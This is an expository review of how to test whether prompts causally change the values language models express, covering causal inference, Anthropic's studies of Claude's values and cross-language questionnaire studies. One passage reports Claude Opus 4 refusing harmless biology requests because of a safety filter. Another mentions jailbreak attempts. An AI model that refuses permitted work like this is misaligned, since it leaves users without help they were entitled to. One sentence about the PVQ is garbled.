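# Measuring whether prompts causally steer the values language models express

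## Expressed values, prompts and the four claims a study can make

Large language models are programs that write text in reply to text, and people often ask them for advice. Advice involves values, because a reply about a job offer or a quarrel with a friend emphasizes some considerations and leaves out others. The mix varies with the model, the language of the conversation and the instructions the model has received. Developers want to control that mix, since a bank and a companionship app need the same model to behave differently. Their cheapest tool is the prompt, an instruction in ordinary language. It is easy to draw the wrong conclusion about whether a prompt causes the values in the replies to change.

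Suppose a founder sends a model the plan for a bakery and asks for feedback. The developer's instructions read: "You advise first-time founders. Be warm and encouraging." The reply praises the idea and the menu, then mentions that the rent looks high. If the developer removes the second sentence and the same model gets the same plan, the reply opens with the rent. Both replies contain the same facts, but they could leave the founder with quite different opinions of the plan.

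### Values, prompts and labels

The warmth in the first reply is an expressed value, meaning a normative consideration (one about what is good or what someone ought to do) that a response states or shows. This does not imply that the model holds that value or any other. Huang, Durmus and colleagues (2025) use nearly the same definition in *Values in the Wild*. They identify values from patterns in the output and make no claim about the model's inner properties. A response can express a value without naming it. If a user complains that a job does not match its description and the model suggests reshaping the role, Huang and colleagues count that as "personal agency"; if it suggests treating the mismatch as a chance to learn, they count that as "professional growth".

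The developer's instructions in the bakery case are a system prompt, which is text that a developer or operator places before a conversation and the user usually does not see. A persona prompt tells the model to answer as a person or character with stated traits or values. A single text can be both, since "system prompt" refers to a text's position and "persona prompt" to its content. A persona can also be partly in the user's message. Anesti, Hill and Joseph (2025), in *Inflation Attitudes of Large Language Models*, divided the persona between the system prompt and the user's message to imitate a British household survey. Their system prompt told GPT-3.5-turbo to pretend to be the person described. The user's message then described, for instance, an upper-middle-class man aged 16 to 24 who rents a house, listed recent price rises, and asked the survey question.

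Studies also need a way to decide whether a reply is warm. When there are hundreds of thousands of replies, researchers use a labelling model, a language model that marks which values appear in a response. Huang and colleagues used one of Anthropic's Claude models to label conversations with Claude, and human reviewers found the labels accurate 98.8% of the time. This is reassuring, but agreeing with a label is a weaker test than choosing the same one independently. For an experiment on prompts, the overall error rate matters less than whether errors are spread evenly across the prompts being compared. A labelling model that is shown the system prompt along with the reply may label the reply warm because the prompt mentions warmth.

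### Instruments made for people

Much of the vocabulary for values comes from surveys of humans. The psychologist Shalom Schwartz distinguishes ten basic values: power, achievement, hedonism, stimulation, self-direction, universalism, benevolence, tradition, conformity and security. In *A Proposal for Measuring Value Orientations across Nations*, Schwartz (2023) arranges them in a circle where neighbouring values share a motive and opposite values conflict. For example, pursuing personal success (achievement) tends to get in the way of helping others (benevolence).

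The Portrait Values Questionnaire (PVQ) measures these ten without mentioning values. Respondents read short portraits, such as one of a man who wants to be rich and own expensive things, and mark how much each person is like them on a six-point scale. The version that Schwartz proposed for the European Social Survey has 21 portraits and takes five or six minutes.

The World Values Survey is much larger and has less theory behind it. Between 1981 and 2020, its teams ran seven waves of interviews with representative national samples from almost 120 societies, using a standard questionnaire on subjects such as democracy, religion, gender equality and immigration. Researchers can compare a model's answers with those of people in each country surveyed.

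Researchers now put such items to models; *Dual Mechanisms of Value Expression*, for example, uses the PVQ with *Dual Mechanisms of Value Expression* (2025)

's own test model, the openly available Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. The transfer is risky because, as Lin (2027) points out in *From Prompts to Constructs*, a review of psychological research on language models, a score could mean something different when a model answers instead of a person. Models sometimes agree both that they are extroverts and that they are introverts, and their training data may have included the questionnaire's items. A model's PVQ score is best read as a record of the values it expresses in one unusual kind of conversation.

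### The effect of a prompt

To say that the extra sentence caused the warmth is to compare the founder's reply with the one that would have come without it. The statistician Paul Holland gave this idea its standard exposition, building on work by Donald Rubin. In the scheme that Holland (1986), in *Statistics and Causal Inference*, lays out, every unit of study (a patient, a pupil, here a user's message) has two potential outcomes, one for each condition. The causal effect on that unit is the difference between them:

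Y(treatment) − Y(control)

An effect is therefore always relative to the control prompt. In the bakery case, the treatment prompt contains the sentence about warmth and the control prompt lacks it. If the control prompt had asked for strictness instead, the gap in warmth would probably have been wider, and nobody could have told how much of it each prompt produced.

No one can observe the same unit's outcome both with and without a treatment, which Holland calls the fundamental problem of causal inference. A pupil who spends a year on a new arithmetic course cannot also have spent that year on the old one. One can test a light switch by flicking it and watching the lamp, but only if the lamp behaves the same way whenever one tries it and one flick doesn't affect the next.

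An experimenter can send a language model the same message under two different prompts, each time in a fresh conversation, so that nothing carries over from one to the other. *Cost Transparency of Enterprise AI Adoption* (2025) describes a simple design of this kind, in which polite and non-polite versions of each prompt are sent to GPT-4-Turbo and the outcome is the length of the reply.

Holland also imagines a lamp that has been going on and off by itself, in which case flicking the switch once proves little. Language models pose the same problem because they ordinarily choose each next piece of text partly at random, so the same message under the same prompt yields different replies. A setting called temperature controls the amount of randomness. At zero the replies hardly vary, though Lin warns that this may be the setting least like ordinary use. *Statistical Foundations of LLM-based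 A/B Testing* (2026) formalizes this by treating each run as one draw from a probability distribution over outcomes, which the treatment and the input determine. The effect of a prompt on a message is then a difference between two distributions.

Suppose, for example, that the labelling model would mark encouragement in 80% of replies to the bakery plan under the treatment prompt and 50% under the control prompt. That is a large effect on that message, 30 percentage points. But if the experimenter ran each prompt only once, the two replies would get the same label half the time. One time in ten, only the control reply would be marked as encouraging, which would suggest the opposite effect (a 20% chance of no encouragement under treatment times a 50% chance of encouragement under control).

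Researchers usually want the average effect, which is the mean difference in an outcome between the treatment prompt and the control prompt over a stated set of user messages. Park and Zhou (2025), in *A fine-grained look at causal effects in causal spaces*, observe that an instruction to answer in a politically neutral tone will change the output markedly if the conversation is about politics and hardly at all otherwise. The same prompt can thus have a large or negligible average effect depending on which messages the experimenter chose, so the set needs to be stated. A thousand replies to the bakery plan give a precise estimate of the effect on that plan, but they are not equivalent to a thousand independent participants, and they don't show what the effect would be on another founder's plan.

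### Confounders and random assignment

Researchers can run both prompts to compare single replies, but not live conversations. The user's second message depends on the first answer, so each conversation happens only once, under one prompt. Researchers who study real use must therefore compare different conversations, which differ in more than their prompts.

The companionship app might use a warm system prompt and the bank a plain one. The app's users write about loneliness and the bank's users about overdrafts, so the app's replies would be warmer even if both companies used the same prompt. The topic here is a confounder, something that affects both which condition a conversation falls under and the values expressed in it. Holland calls the raw gap between two such groups the prima facie causal effect, and it can be far from the true effect. Statistical adjustment helps with the confounders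 that researchers have recorded.

Random assignment also deals with the others. If researchers assign prompts to conversations at random, then topic, user and hour of the day are not systematically related to the prompt, so the difference between the group averages estimates the prompt's average effect.

Randomisation cannot fix a treatment that changes two things at once, however. Lin cites a study of culture that used Chinese prompts to simulate Chinese subjects and English prompts to simulate Americans. Culture and language varied together, so random assignment could not have separated their effects. The remedy was to test each identity in each language.

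### Four claims of rising strength

Lin's general rule is that more ambitious claims need more evidence. A study of prompts and values can make four claims, which the rule ranks by how much evidence they need.

The difference claim, the weakest of the four, is that expressed values differ between conditions. Anthropic's *Claude’s values across models and languages* supports one such claim. Claude's replies lean furthest towards warmth in Hindi and Arabic and towards rigour in English and Russian, even after controls for task, topic and the values that users express. Two people who ask about the same business plan in Hindi and in Russian may therefore get different impressions of it. Anthropic writes that it does not yet know why the replies differ. A difference claim requires a measure that works equally well in both conditions and enough conversations to rule out chance. It doesn't require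 an experiment, but it also doesn't show that changing the condition would change the values.

The text claim is that this particular prompt text changes the expressed values. It requires an intervention in which the experimenter sets the prompt, holds the model version and sampling settings fixed, and either compares repeated runs on the same messages or assigns prompts at random. *Do LLMs Have Values?* (2026) reports such a result: adding situational scenarios to prompts shifted the distribution of expressed values in particular directions rather than just scattering it. A text claim is enough for many purposes. For example, a developer who intends to deploy exactly those two sentences about first-time founders doesn't need to know which feature of them changes the expressed values.

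The value claim is that the value content of the prompt produces the change, whatever the wording. Anyone who says that asking for *warmth* made the replies warmer is making this claim. The bakery experiment cannot support it, because the treatment prompt is also longer than the control, ends on a command, and contains the word "encouraging", which the model may echo. *Compared to What?* (Yang, Levy and colleagues, 2026) shows how badly such wording differences can mislead. Swapping the patient's gender in medical questions changed a model's answers about as often as rewording the questions did. A value claim therefore needs several wording versions, meaning different texts that carry the same intended instruction, and an effect larger than the paraphrase baseline, which is the change that rewording alone causes.

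The character claim is the strongest, that the change is general, lasting and specific. The adviser would have to be warm about a failed exam as well as a bakery, and still be warm forty messages later with an irritable user. It would also have to keep mentioning the rent, because a prompt that made it more encouraging but less accurate would have a side effect, a change the prompt was not meant to make. To test this claim, the experimenter must add unfamiliar tasks, long conversations and measures of things that should not change.

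Studies also need to measure behaviour, where trait labels can be ambiguous. Lin describes simulations of Stanley Milgram's obedience experiments, in which an authority orders the participant to give a learner what seem to be electric shocks. Models prompted to be highly agreeable stopped obeying much earlier than models with no personality prompt. The prompt had the opposite of its intended effect if agreeableness means compliance, but worked fairly well if it means concern for the learner. An experimenter who doesn't choose a definition before the trial can count either more or less obedience as a success.

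## Values in real conversations, compared across models and languages

Anthropic can study far more conversations with Claude than anyone outside the company, and its researchers have published two large studies of the values in them. The 2025 study produced a list of values. The 2026 study reduced that list to four scales and used them to compare models and languages. Neither study experimentally changed prompts, so both support only claims about differences, not causes. But a prompt experiment could use their measure, and it would need to avoid the problems that keep their results from showing causes.

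### From transcripts to 3,307 values

Huang and colleagues randomly sampled 700,000 conversations from one week of February 2025 on Claude.ai, Anthropic's chat site. About 91% were with Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Many conversations leave little room for values, such as when someone asks for the capital of France, so a smaller Claude model graded each one on a four-step scale from purely objective to purely subjective. The researchers kept the conversations in the two most subjective grades, which left 308,210, or 44% of the sample. This category is broader than "subjective" suggests. It covers a person wondering whether to leave a tech job for a rural homestead, but when the researchers tried the filter on public chat logs, it also let through a request to shorten the product titles of artificial puddings.

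Claude 3.5 Sonnet then read each remaining conversation and named the values in the assistant's messages, in one to four words each. The prompt listed places to look, such as where the assistant helps the user achieve something the user values, brings in a consideration the user had not raised, or redirects a request. For the pudding titles, the output was "helpfulness, efficiency, clarity, practical competence". The labelling model had no list to choose from and produced 3,307 distinct values across the whole sample. To protect users' privacy, the researchers collected only the values that users stated outright. 54.9% of the conversations contained no such statement, whereas only 1.4% contained no value on Claude's side.

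Helpfulness, professionalism, transparency, clarity and thoroughness make up nearly a quarter of all the values the labelling model found in Claude's replies. Helpfulness was the most common, appearing in 23.4% of conversations, though it seems unlikely that Claude was unhelpful in the rest. When a labelling model names values freely, a missing label can mean that the value was absent or just that other values stood out more. A prompt that made replies strikingly warm could therefore lower the count for helpfulness without making the replies less helpful.

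In a small human check, six reviewers read 80 conversations that users had submitted as feedback, since nobody was allowed to read the main sample. They considered which values they would have named, then judged whether the labels covered those values without reading too much or too little into the text. The 98.8% accuracy for Claude's values corresponds to 79 of the 80 conversations. The researchers did not test how much the reviewers agreed with one another.

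The reviewers also found a problem with text that users ask Claude to write. If a user asks for a prayer, "religious devotion" shapes the reply and so meets the definition of an expressed value, but it is there because the user wanted a prayer. A model will therefore look devout if its users request many prayers, or commercial if they request many adverts.

To find out which values go with which tasks, Huang and colleagues compared the number of conversations in which a value and a task occurred together (O) with the number they would expect if the two were unrelated (E):

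r = (O − E) / √(E × (1 − p) × (1 − q))

Here p is the value's share of all the observations and q is the task's share. The result is roughly a count of standard errors, and Huang and colleagues treated anything above 4.33 as significant, a strict threshold that accounts for their 3,307 comparisons. "Healthy boundaries" was associated with relationship advice, and "historical accuracy" with controversial historical events (r = 24.55). The researchers read a larger r as a stronger association, but r also grows with the amount of data. Ten times as many conversations with the same pattern would roughly triple it.

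### From 339 labels to four axes

Privacy rules limited the 2025 study to aggregate counts, which by default could relate only two attributes at a time, such as values and tasks. This made it hard to compare how two models respond when their users bring the same tasks, topics and values. Anthropic was able to make this comparison in a study published in July 2026, which covers 309,815 subjective conversations. The Decoder's *Claude responds with more warmth in Hindi and more rigor in Russian* dates the conversations to two weeks in May 2026. The researchers sampled equally from three models (Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7) and the 20 most common languages on the site, with about 5,000 conversations for each of the 60 combinations. The sample is good for comparisons but doesn't resemble ordinary traffic, since Dutch counts for as much as English.

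The researchers first merged values with similar meanings by hand, which shortened the list to 339. The labelling model then marked each value as present or absent in every conversation. A checklist is less arbitrary than free naming, because the labelling model has to check for even obvious values such as helpfulness every time. But the list comes from what older models expressed in early 2025, so it cannot capture any new values that the 2026 models might express.

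The result is in effect a table with 309,815 rows, 339 columns and some 105 million marks. To reduce it, Anthropic used dimensionality reduction, a family of statistical techniques that look for columns that rise and fall together. In a simplified form, each conversation gets a score on each axis:

score = Σ w × (x − e)

For each value, x is 1 if the value is present and 0 if not, e is its expected frequency given the conversation's task, topic and user-expressed values, and w is its weight on that axis. Suppose encouragement appears in 60% of replies to business plans like the bakery's. Then e is 0.6, so a reply with encouragement scores 0.4w for that value and a reply without it scores −0.6w. Values that tend to occur together have weights of the same sign, while values that tend to displace each other have weights of opposite signs. The opposition between warmth and rigour therefore comes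 from the conversations rather than from a theory like Schwartz's circle.

Anthropic kept four axes. Deference versus caution contrasts accommodation and respect for preferences with responsible guidance and harm reduction. Warmth versus rigour contrasts positive framing and encouragement with accuracy and transparency. Depth versus brevity contrasts nuance and critical thinking with brevity and compliance. Candour versus execution contrasts intellectual honesty and humility with optimization and a focus on results. These names only summarize the values on each axis. Transparency, for example, is among the strongest contributors to both rigour and candour, so making a reply more transparent moves it toward both.

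Together the four axes capture 15% of the variation that remains after the controls. If that variation were spread evenly over 339 independent directions, any four would capture only 1.2%. But the axes miss the other 85%, so a prompt could change a model's replies considerably without moving any of the four scores much.

The Decoder reports that more deference tended to come with less caution, and more warmth with less rigour, but that depth and brevity could appear in the same conversation, as could candour and execution. A score near zero on the depth/brevity or candour/execution axis may therefore mean that a reply has both qualities or neither. Experimenters would be wise to report the rates of the underlying labels as well as the axis scores, so that readers can distinguish the two cases.

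### Where the models and languages fall

Anthropic averaged the scores of each model's conversations. It reports how far each average is from the overall mean in units of σ, the standard deviation of the scores across all conversations.

| Model | Deference or caution | Warmth or rigour | Depth or brevity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 4.6 | deference, 0.14σ | warmth, 0.17σ | brevity, 0.14σ |
| Opus 4.6 | deference, 0.09σ | rigour, 0.10σ | brevity, 0.08σ |
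| Opus 4.7 | caution, 0.24σ | rigour, about 0.07σ | depth, 0.23σ |

Opus 4.7's figure for rigour can be calculated from the other two models' figures, since the three samples are the same size and their positions should add up to about zero. The result is slightly lower than Opus 4.6's, which is slightly odd because Anthropic describes Opus 4.7 as the model that leans most towards rigour. The difference is too small for users to notice. On the fourth axis, Opus 4.7 leans towards candour and Opus 4.6 towards execution.

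The labelling model also wrote a short description of how each value showed up. In these descriptions, Sonnet 4.6 more often affirms the user's ideas, jokes and offers comfort. Opus 4.7 more often challenges false assumptions, criticizes the user's work frankly and mentions risks the user didn't ask about. Opus 4.6 gets straight to the point and stays within the request.

The widest gap in the table is between Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.7 on deference and caution, at 0.14σ + 0.24σ = 0.38σ. In a random pair of conversations, one from each model, the Opus 4.7 conversation will be the more cautious about 61% of the time, compared with 50% for two identical models. This assumes that scores are roughly normal and that each model's scores have a standard deviation of about 1σ. The difference between the two scores then has a standard deviation of √2σ, or 1.41σ, so the gap is 0.38/1.41 = 0.27 standard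 deviations, and 61% of the area under a normal curve lies below that point. The choice of model accounts for only about 3% of the variation in scores on this axis.

A gap that is small in this sense can still be measured precisely. With about 103,000 conversations per model, the standard error of the gap is about 0.004σ, assuming the conversations are independent. The gap is more than 80 times that size, so chance is not a plausible explanation. For a single model in a single language, the standard error of an average is closer to 0.014σ, which is still small.

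Anthropic finds it reassuring that the profiles match what people already thought of these models. Users have remarked that Opus 4.7 hedges a lot, and Anthropic described Sonnet 4.6 as warm when it launched the model. The match suggests that the axes aren't measuring noise, but as the Decoder notes, agreement with a company's own descriptions of its models is not an independent check.

The values Claude expresses differ most between languages on two axes, warmth versus rigour and candour versus execution. Claude is warmest in Hindi and Arabic, where its replies contain more polite language, playfulness and affirmation of people's work. In English and Russian it leans towards rigour, more often correcting details and asking for evidence. It leans furthest towards candour in Dutch, where it tends to admit its errors, and furthest towards execution in Indonesian. English and Arabic conversations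 lean in opposite directions on every axis, with English towards caution, rigour, depth and candour, and Arabic towards deference, warmth, brevity and execution.

### Why a precise difference is not yet a causal one

These users chose their own model and language, and people who make different choices may also differ in how they ask. The 2025 study contains a good example of how much this self-selection can matter.

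Huang and colleagues compared Claude 3.5 Sonnet with Claude 3 Opus, an older and larger model that few people were still using. Opus strongly resisted the user's values in 9.5% of conversations, against 3.0% for 3.5 Sonnet. However, Opus had an unusual group of users, whose two most common requests were for academic papers and fiction. The researchers therefore also compared Opus with their main sample, which was mostly 3.5 Sonnet, on two kinds of task. Opus strongly resisted less often than the main sample in both, at 7.9% against 9.4% in creative writing and 0.0% against 0.7% in software development. Unless Opus behaved very differently in other tasks, a good part of its higher overall rate came from what people were asking it to do.

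Opus also gave strong support more often overall (43.8% against 27.8%). This gap remained in creative writing (58.7% against 40.2%) but disappeared in software.

The July study controls for task in every comparison, and also for topic and user-expressed values, which is an improvement. But it can only control for differences that its records capture. For example, two founders may both ask for feedback on a plan for a small food business and say that they value honesty, but one is a nervous first-timer who has already signed the lease, while the other has opened three restaurants and writes in clipped notes. A model may answer them differently, and if experienced founders tend to pick Opus 4.7, the difference will look like a property of Opus 4.7. Anthropic mentions age, profession, region and subtle differences in tone and style as things that may shape the values Claude expresses.

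Comparing values across languages is even harder than comparing them across models, because in real conversations a change of language usually means a change of user. The same person may use two models and even ask both the same question, but the people who write to Claude in Hindi and those who write in Russian are almost entirely different populations, with different jobs, reasons for using a chatbot and ideas of what a polite answer sounds like. Value questionnaires avoid part of this problem because researchers can translate an item and put it to a model in every language without involving users.

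One of the controls, the values a user expresses, may itself be partly a result of what the model says. Users don't express all their values in the first message, and they react to what they read. Someone who gets three warnings about rent may start to say that they want to be careful. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that their method does not capture whether the user or the assistant expressed a value first. If the model influences what users say, adjusting for what they say removes some of the model's influence from the results.

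Suppose a researcher randomly assigns 200 founders to two models, 100 to each, and checks whether the closing advice is cautious. The more cautious model brings up risks early, and 60 of its founders then say they want to play it safe, compared with 20 of the other model's. With either model, founders who say this get cautious closing advice 80% of the time, and the rest get it 30% of the time. The cautious model therefore gives cautious closing advice to 60 founders (48 + 12) and the other model to 40 (16 + 24), so the choice of model made a difference of 20 percentage points. But a researcher who compares only founders with the same stated values will find the same rates for both models, 80% among founders who said they want to play it safe and 30% among the rest, and will report no effect.

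Such an adjustment can also produce a difference in the wrong direction. Suppose half of all founders are worriers. With the plainer model, only the worriers say they want to play it safe, but with the cautious model, all founders do. Among founders who say it, everyone using the plainer model is a worrier, compared with half of those using the cautious model. If anxious messages draw careful replies from any model, the plainer model will look more cautious in this group.

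Leaving user values out of the analysis would also be a problem, because some users already hold firm values and choose their model accordingly. It is better to adjust only for values in the opening message, which the user wrote before the model replied. This is still imperfect for comparing languages, because the language itself may affect how a user opens (with more courtesies, for example). A researcher has to decide whether to count that as part of the effect of language or remove it.

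It is hard to say how much any of this distorts the published positions. The model differences are probably mostly real, since they remain after controlling for the most obvious confounders and fit with how the replies read. The language differences call for more caution as evidence about Claude, though they may describe quite accurately the replies that users in each language receive.

### A model that labels its own family

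Claude did the labelling in both studies. Huang and colleagues say Claude may be predisposed to find "helpful" behaviour because its training emphasized helpfulness, but may also be better at recognizing the principles behind another Claude model's replies. The Decoder reports that the labelling model in the July study was Sonnet 4.6, one of the three models compared, so it labelled its own replies as well as those of the other two.

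As with prompts, a labelling bias that is the same across models and languages would do little harm to the comparison. A bias that varies could distort it, for instance if the labelling model detects warmth more easily in its own style of writing, or mistakes an ordinary Hindi courtesy for personal warmth. The labels themselves are short English phrases, which Huang and colleagues acknowledge may underrepresent other cultures' perspectives.

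To test whether language affects the labels, Anthropic translated 800 conversations into eight languages and labelled each version. The test is sensible because translation keeps the content the same, so if the labels shift between versions, the likely cause is the labelling model or the translation rather than how Claude answered. However, if all eight are among the study's 20 languages, the other 12 were not tested. The labelling model might also misread forms of address and humour that appear in replies written for a Hindi speaker but may be missing from translated ones. Good average agreement can hide a small lean on one axis, and the study is about differences that small. Anthropic does not rule out a remaining bias.

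It would help to check the value labels by having another company's model label a sample of the same conversations, and by having native speakers label some of them without seeing the existing labels. Privacy complicates both checks because the conversations belong to users. Anthropic's appendix to *Enabling independent research on how people use Claude* (2026) describes a pilot with research groups at Stanford and Oxford and with METR, a non-profit that evaluates advanced AI models. A similar arrangement could eventually let outsiders check the value labels too.

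### What real conversations add

These weaknesses come with observing a model in real use, which is still worthwhile for some purposes. The conversations contain what people actually bring to Claude, in representative proportions in at least the 2025 sample, so researchers did not have to guess which dilemmas matter.

Huang and colleagues' sample was large enough to reveal rare values such as "dominance" and "amorality". Most of these appeared in around 0.01% of conversations, or about 30 in the sample, so a test with a few hundred prompts would most likely have missed them. The values often clustered around particular tasks, and the researchers reported them to Anthropic's safety teams as possible jailbreaks, which are attempts to get around a model's safeguards.

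Open naming can also find values that researchers might not think to ask about. When Claude mildly resisted a user, one of the most characteristic values was "responsible gambling", which is not among Schwartz's ten. Anthropic has since used the list of 3,307 values to write scenarios that force a choice between two of them, and compared the responses of twelve models from several companies.

Huang and colleagues ran a second version of their labelling prompt that counted only values that Claude put into words. Intellectual honesty and harm prevention became prominent, while the everyday service values, which Claude mostly shows by doing the job, became less so. Claude also stated its values more often when it was resisting or redirecting a user. Asking a model what it values will thus probably give a different profile from watching it help with a business plan, and a prompt might well change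 the first profile without changing the second.

One open question at the end of the July study is how reliably anyone can steer the values Claude expresses. Anthropic suggests adjusting the character training or the system prompt, then using the axes to check whether the expressed values shift as expected. A system prompt change would be fairly easy to test, and replaying the same user messages under the old and new prompts would remove the self-selection. If a developer adds "Be warm and encouraging", the replies should move towards warmth. Neither study tested whether they would also lose rigour, as the usual pattern across conversations suggests, or whether a prompt can add warmth without reducing rigour.

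## Value questionnaires given to many models in many languages

The people in Anthropic's data chose their own questions and language, and usually their own model. With a questionnaire, the researcher chooses all three, so differences between users can't explain the results. However, the answers come from an unusual kind of conversation.

### Twelve models, one request

Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025), in *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models*, compared twelve models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI on identical requests. They mainly wanted to find where model specifications, the documents in which developers set out how their models should behave, contradict themselves or give no guidance.

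Zhang and colleagues drew 150,000 random pairs from Huang and colleagues' list of values. For each pair, a language model wrote a user request that made it hard to satisfy both values, plus versions in which the user already leaned towards one of them. This produced over 300,000 distinct requests. In one, the user asks whether an internet company that serves wealthy cities and poor rural areas should charge the rural customers less. Claude Opus 4 argued strongly for the lower price, while GPT-4.1 stressed profitability.

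Claude Opus 4 wrote a scale of possible answers to each request, from strongly opposing a value (0) to strongly favouring it (6), then scored each model's response by matching it to the closest answer. The researchers calculated the standard deviation of the models' scores for each of the two values and used the larger as the measure of disagreement. If six models score 5 on social equity and the other six score 2, the standard deviation is 1.5, the threshold for a high-disagreement request.

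At least two models differed meaningfully on more than 220,000 requests, and much more widely on more than 70,000. These counts don't show how often models would disagree in everyday use, because the requests were designed to make them disagree. On the high-disagreement requests, Claude models more often expressed ethical responsibility, OpenAI's models efficiency, and Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 4 emotional depth. Business effectiveness followed no clear pattern by company, though some models expressed it 4.5 times as often as others. A Claude model made these judgments using values from Claude's own conversations, which Zhang and colleagues acknowledge as a possible bias.

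Giving every model the same requests rules out differences between users as an explanation, but differences in responses could still come from anything that went into the models. Zhang and colleagues list pretraining data, later alignment data and the developer's specification as possible sources of the patterns, but cannot separate their effects. Software outside the model can also affect responses. Claude Opus 4 refused biology requests far more often than usual, including a harmless request for a synthetic biology study plan, mainly because Anthropic had deployed it with a safety filter for biological risks. Someone who saw only the responses might have concluded that Opus 4 valued caution more than Claude Sonnet 4 did.

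Models also differ in size. Zhong, Yun and Sun (2024), in *Cultural Value Differences of LLMs*, found larger differences in cultural values between sizes of the same model, such as the small and large versions of Llama 2, than between Llama 2 and its competitor Mixtral. To attribute a difference in values to one factor, a researcher would need two models that differ only in that factor, and hardly anyone outside the developers can train such a pair.

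### Eleven languages, with and without a nationality

*LLMs and Cultural Values* (2025) is among the largest studies to vary the language of a questionnaire. The researchers asked ten models, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and DeepSeek-V3, 39 questions from the World Values Survey and 24 from the Values Survey Module. The latter grew out of Geert Hofstede's work on employees of an international company and yields scores on six dimensions, such as individualism. The researchers paired each of eleven languages with one country (Hindi with India, for example), and native speakers checked the translations. They ran every prompt twelve times, each time in a new conversation, and collected 332,640 responses.

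The study tested whether the language of a question matters more than the perspective the model is asked to take. Some prompts asked the model, in the local language, to reply as "a human". Others asked it to reply as, say, an Indian person, either in the local language or in English.

The researchers also used prompts that specified no perspective, but left them out of most of their analysis. Asked how important leisure was in its life, GPT-4 sometimes answered "very important" and sometimes "not at all important", on the grounds that an AI needs no leisure, so an average of its answers would not represent anyone's values.

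| Prompt | Spread, Hofstede | Spread, World Values Survey | Match with humans, Hofstede | Match with humans, World Values Survey |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Local language, "a human" | 0.21 | 0.16 | 0.10 | 0.23 |
| Local language, nationality | 0.24 | 0.20 | 0.28 | 0.38 |
| English, nationality | 0.15 | 0.18 | 0.53 | 0.44 |

Spread measures how much the answers varied. It is the standard deviation of the eleven countries' answers divided by their mean, averaged over questions and models. The match is the correlation between the models' answers and real respondents' answers across the eleven countries, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is none.

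Changing the prompt's language moved the answers about as much as changing the nationality it named, a little less on the World Values Survey and rather more on Hofstede's questions. But changing the language moved them in directions that had little to do with how people in the corresponding countries answer. Naming a nationality brought the answers closer to those of people in that country, and this worked best in English. The models evidently had some information about national opinion, but using the local language alone did little to bring it out.

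A correlation across countries can hide a large error, however. Suppose people's average acceptance of divorce is 8 out of 10 in one country, 5 in a second and 2 in a third, and a model gives 9, 8.5 and 8. The correlation is 1, but the model's answers barely differ between countries. The researchers therefore also compared the models' full sets of answers to 23 World Values Survey questions with those of each country. When they asked the models in English to answer as an Indian person, the average correlation was 0.20 with Indian respondents and 0.67 with German ones. Asking for an Egyptian person's answers worked better, with average correlations of 0.48 for Egyptians and 0.39 for Germans. In general, the models stayed close to the values of the Netherlands, Germany, the United States and Japan.

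The nationality prompts also brought out clichés. Gemini, answering as a Dutch person, described its ideal job as leading bicycle tours past windmills and tulip fields, and Llama sometimes began its Russian answers with "Comrade". A closer match with survey averages may mean that a model is good at predicting what people in a country tend to say, but its advice to someone there might not change in the same way.

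### What translation changes besides the language

Translation may slightly change the meaning of a survey question. The English survey asks whether "having casual sex" is justifiable. The researchers translate the German version back as sex with frequently changing partners in fleeting relationships, and the Arabic one as sex outside a formal or marital relationship. A model that is less accepting in Arabic may just be answering a narrower question. These are the survey's official wordings, so comparisons of people's answers across languages have the same problem.

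The language of a question also gives clues about who is asking and who is expected to answer. Lin describes this problem more generally, as a model inferring background facts from the one detail the experimenter meant to change. A question in Farsi may suggest an Iranian respondent, a religious setting or a wish for discretion, even if the experimenter specified none of these.

Language can affect whether a model answers. Asked to reply as a human, GPT-4 gave a usable answer 91% of the time in English but 36% in Farsi. If it tends to refuse particular questions, such as those on abortion, the remaining Farsi answers cover a different mix of questions than the English answers. Researchers should therefore compare refusal rates before they compare values.

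### Crossing language with identity

Luther and Brown (2025), in *DeepSeek's WEIRD Behavior*, separated the effects of language and assigned nationality by testing every combination of two languages (English and Simplified Chinese) and three system prompts (no nationality, American or Chinese). They gave Hofstede's 24 questions to six models, including GPT-5 and DeepSeek-V3.1, and collected 20 complete surveys for each combination. They added up how far each model's scores were from the published scores for China and the United States.

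Dividing their totals for China by the six models and six dimensions gives the average gap, in points on a scale that runs roughly from 0 to 100:

| | No nationality | Chinese nationality |
|---|---|---|
| English | 37.5 | 26.3 |
| Simplified Chinese | 31.8 | 29.4 |

Comparing only the English prompt that named no nationality with the Chinese prompt that named a Chinese one would have shown the gap shrinking by 8.1 points, but not why. Testing all four combinations showed that naming a Chinese nationality reduced the gap by 11.2 points in English but by only 2.4 in Chinese. Switching to Chinese reduced it by 5.7 points when the prompt named no nationality, but increased it by 3.1 when the prompt named a Chinese one. Language therefore has no single effect here, and its average effect, a reduction of 1.3 points, matches neither case.

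The size of these gaps is less certain than their order. Hofstede's formulas include a constant for each dimension, and the constants used for the published national scores are undisclosed. *LLMs and Cultural Values* therefore avoids comparing absolute scores, whereas Luther and Brown chose constants that fitted the scores into the range from 0 to 100. They also reworded the questions to ask about "the average person", so the answers are partly guesses about other people. Still, both studies found, using different measures, that stating a nationality works better in English than in the local language.

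The six models also differed from one another. GPT-4.1 came closest to China when the questions were in Chinese and the prompt named no nationality. Both DeepSeek models, though made by a Chinese company, stayed closer to the United States than to China in all six combinations.

The same design could show whether Hindi itself makes Claude warmer, as the conversation data might suggest. A researcher would translate one bakery plan into Hindi and Russian, then write three versions in each language, with the founder living in India, in Russia or in no stated country. If the replies were warmer in Hindi wherever the founder lived, the language or the translation would be responsible. If they were warmer for founders in India in both languages, the country would be responsible.

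### When the user mentions a country

*Does Claude's Constitution Have a Culture?* (Pourdavood, 2026) tested the effect of a user saying where they live, a weaker cue than asking the model to answer as someone from there. Anthropic trains Claude partly on a written statement of principles, its constitution, and Pourdavood examined whether this ties Claude to one culture's values. The test used Claude Sonnet 4 and 55 World Values Survey questions on which countries differ widely.

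Claude received each question in two forms. In the direct form, it chose an option from the survey's scale, five times per question. In the advice form, a user asked for advice on a situation involving the same value. For the question about homosexuality, a parent from a traditional family wrote that their 19-year-old son had just come out, that the grandparents disapproved, and that the other parent wanted to support him. A second instance of Claude read each piece of advice and placed it on the survey's scale.

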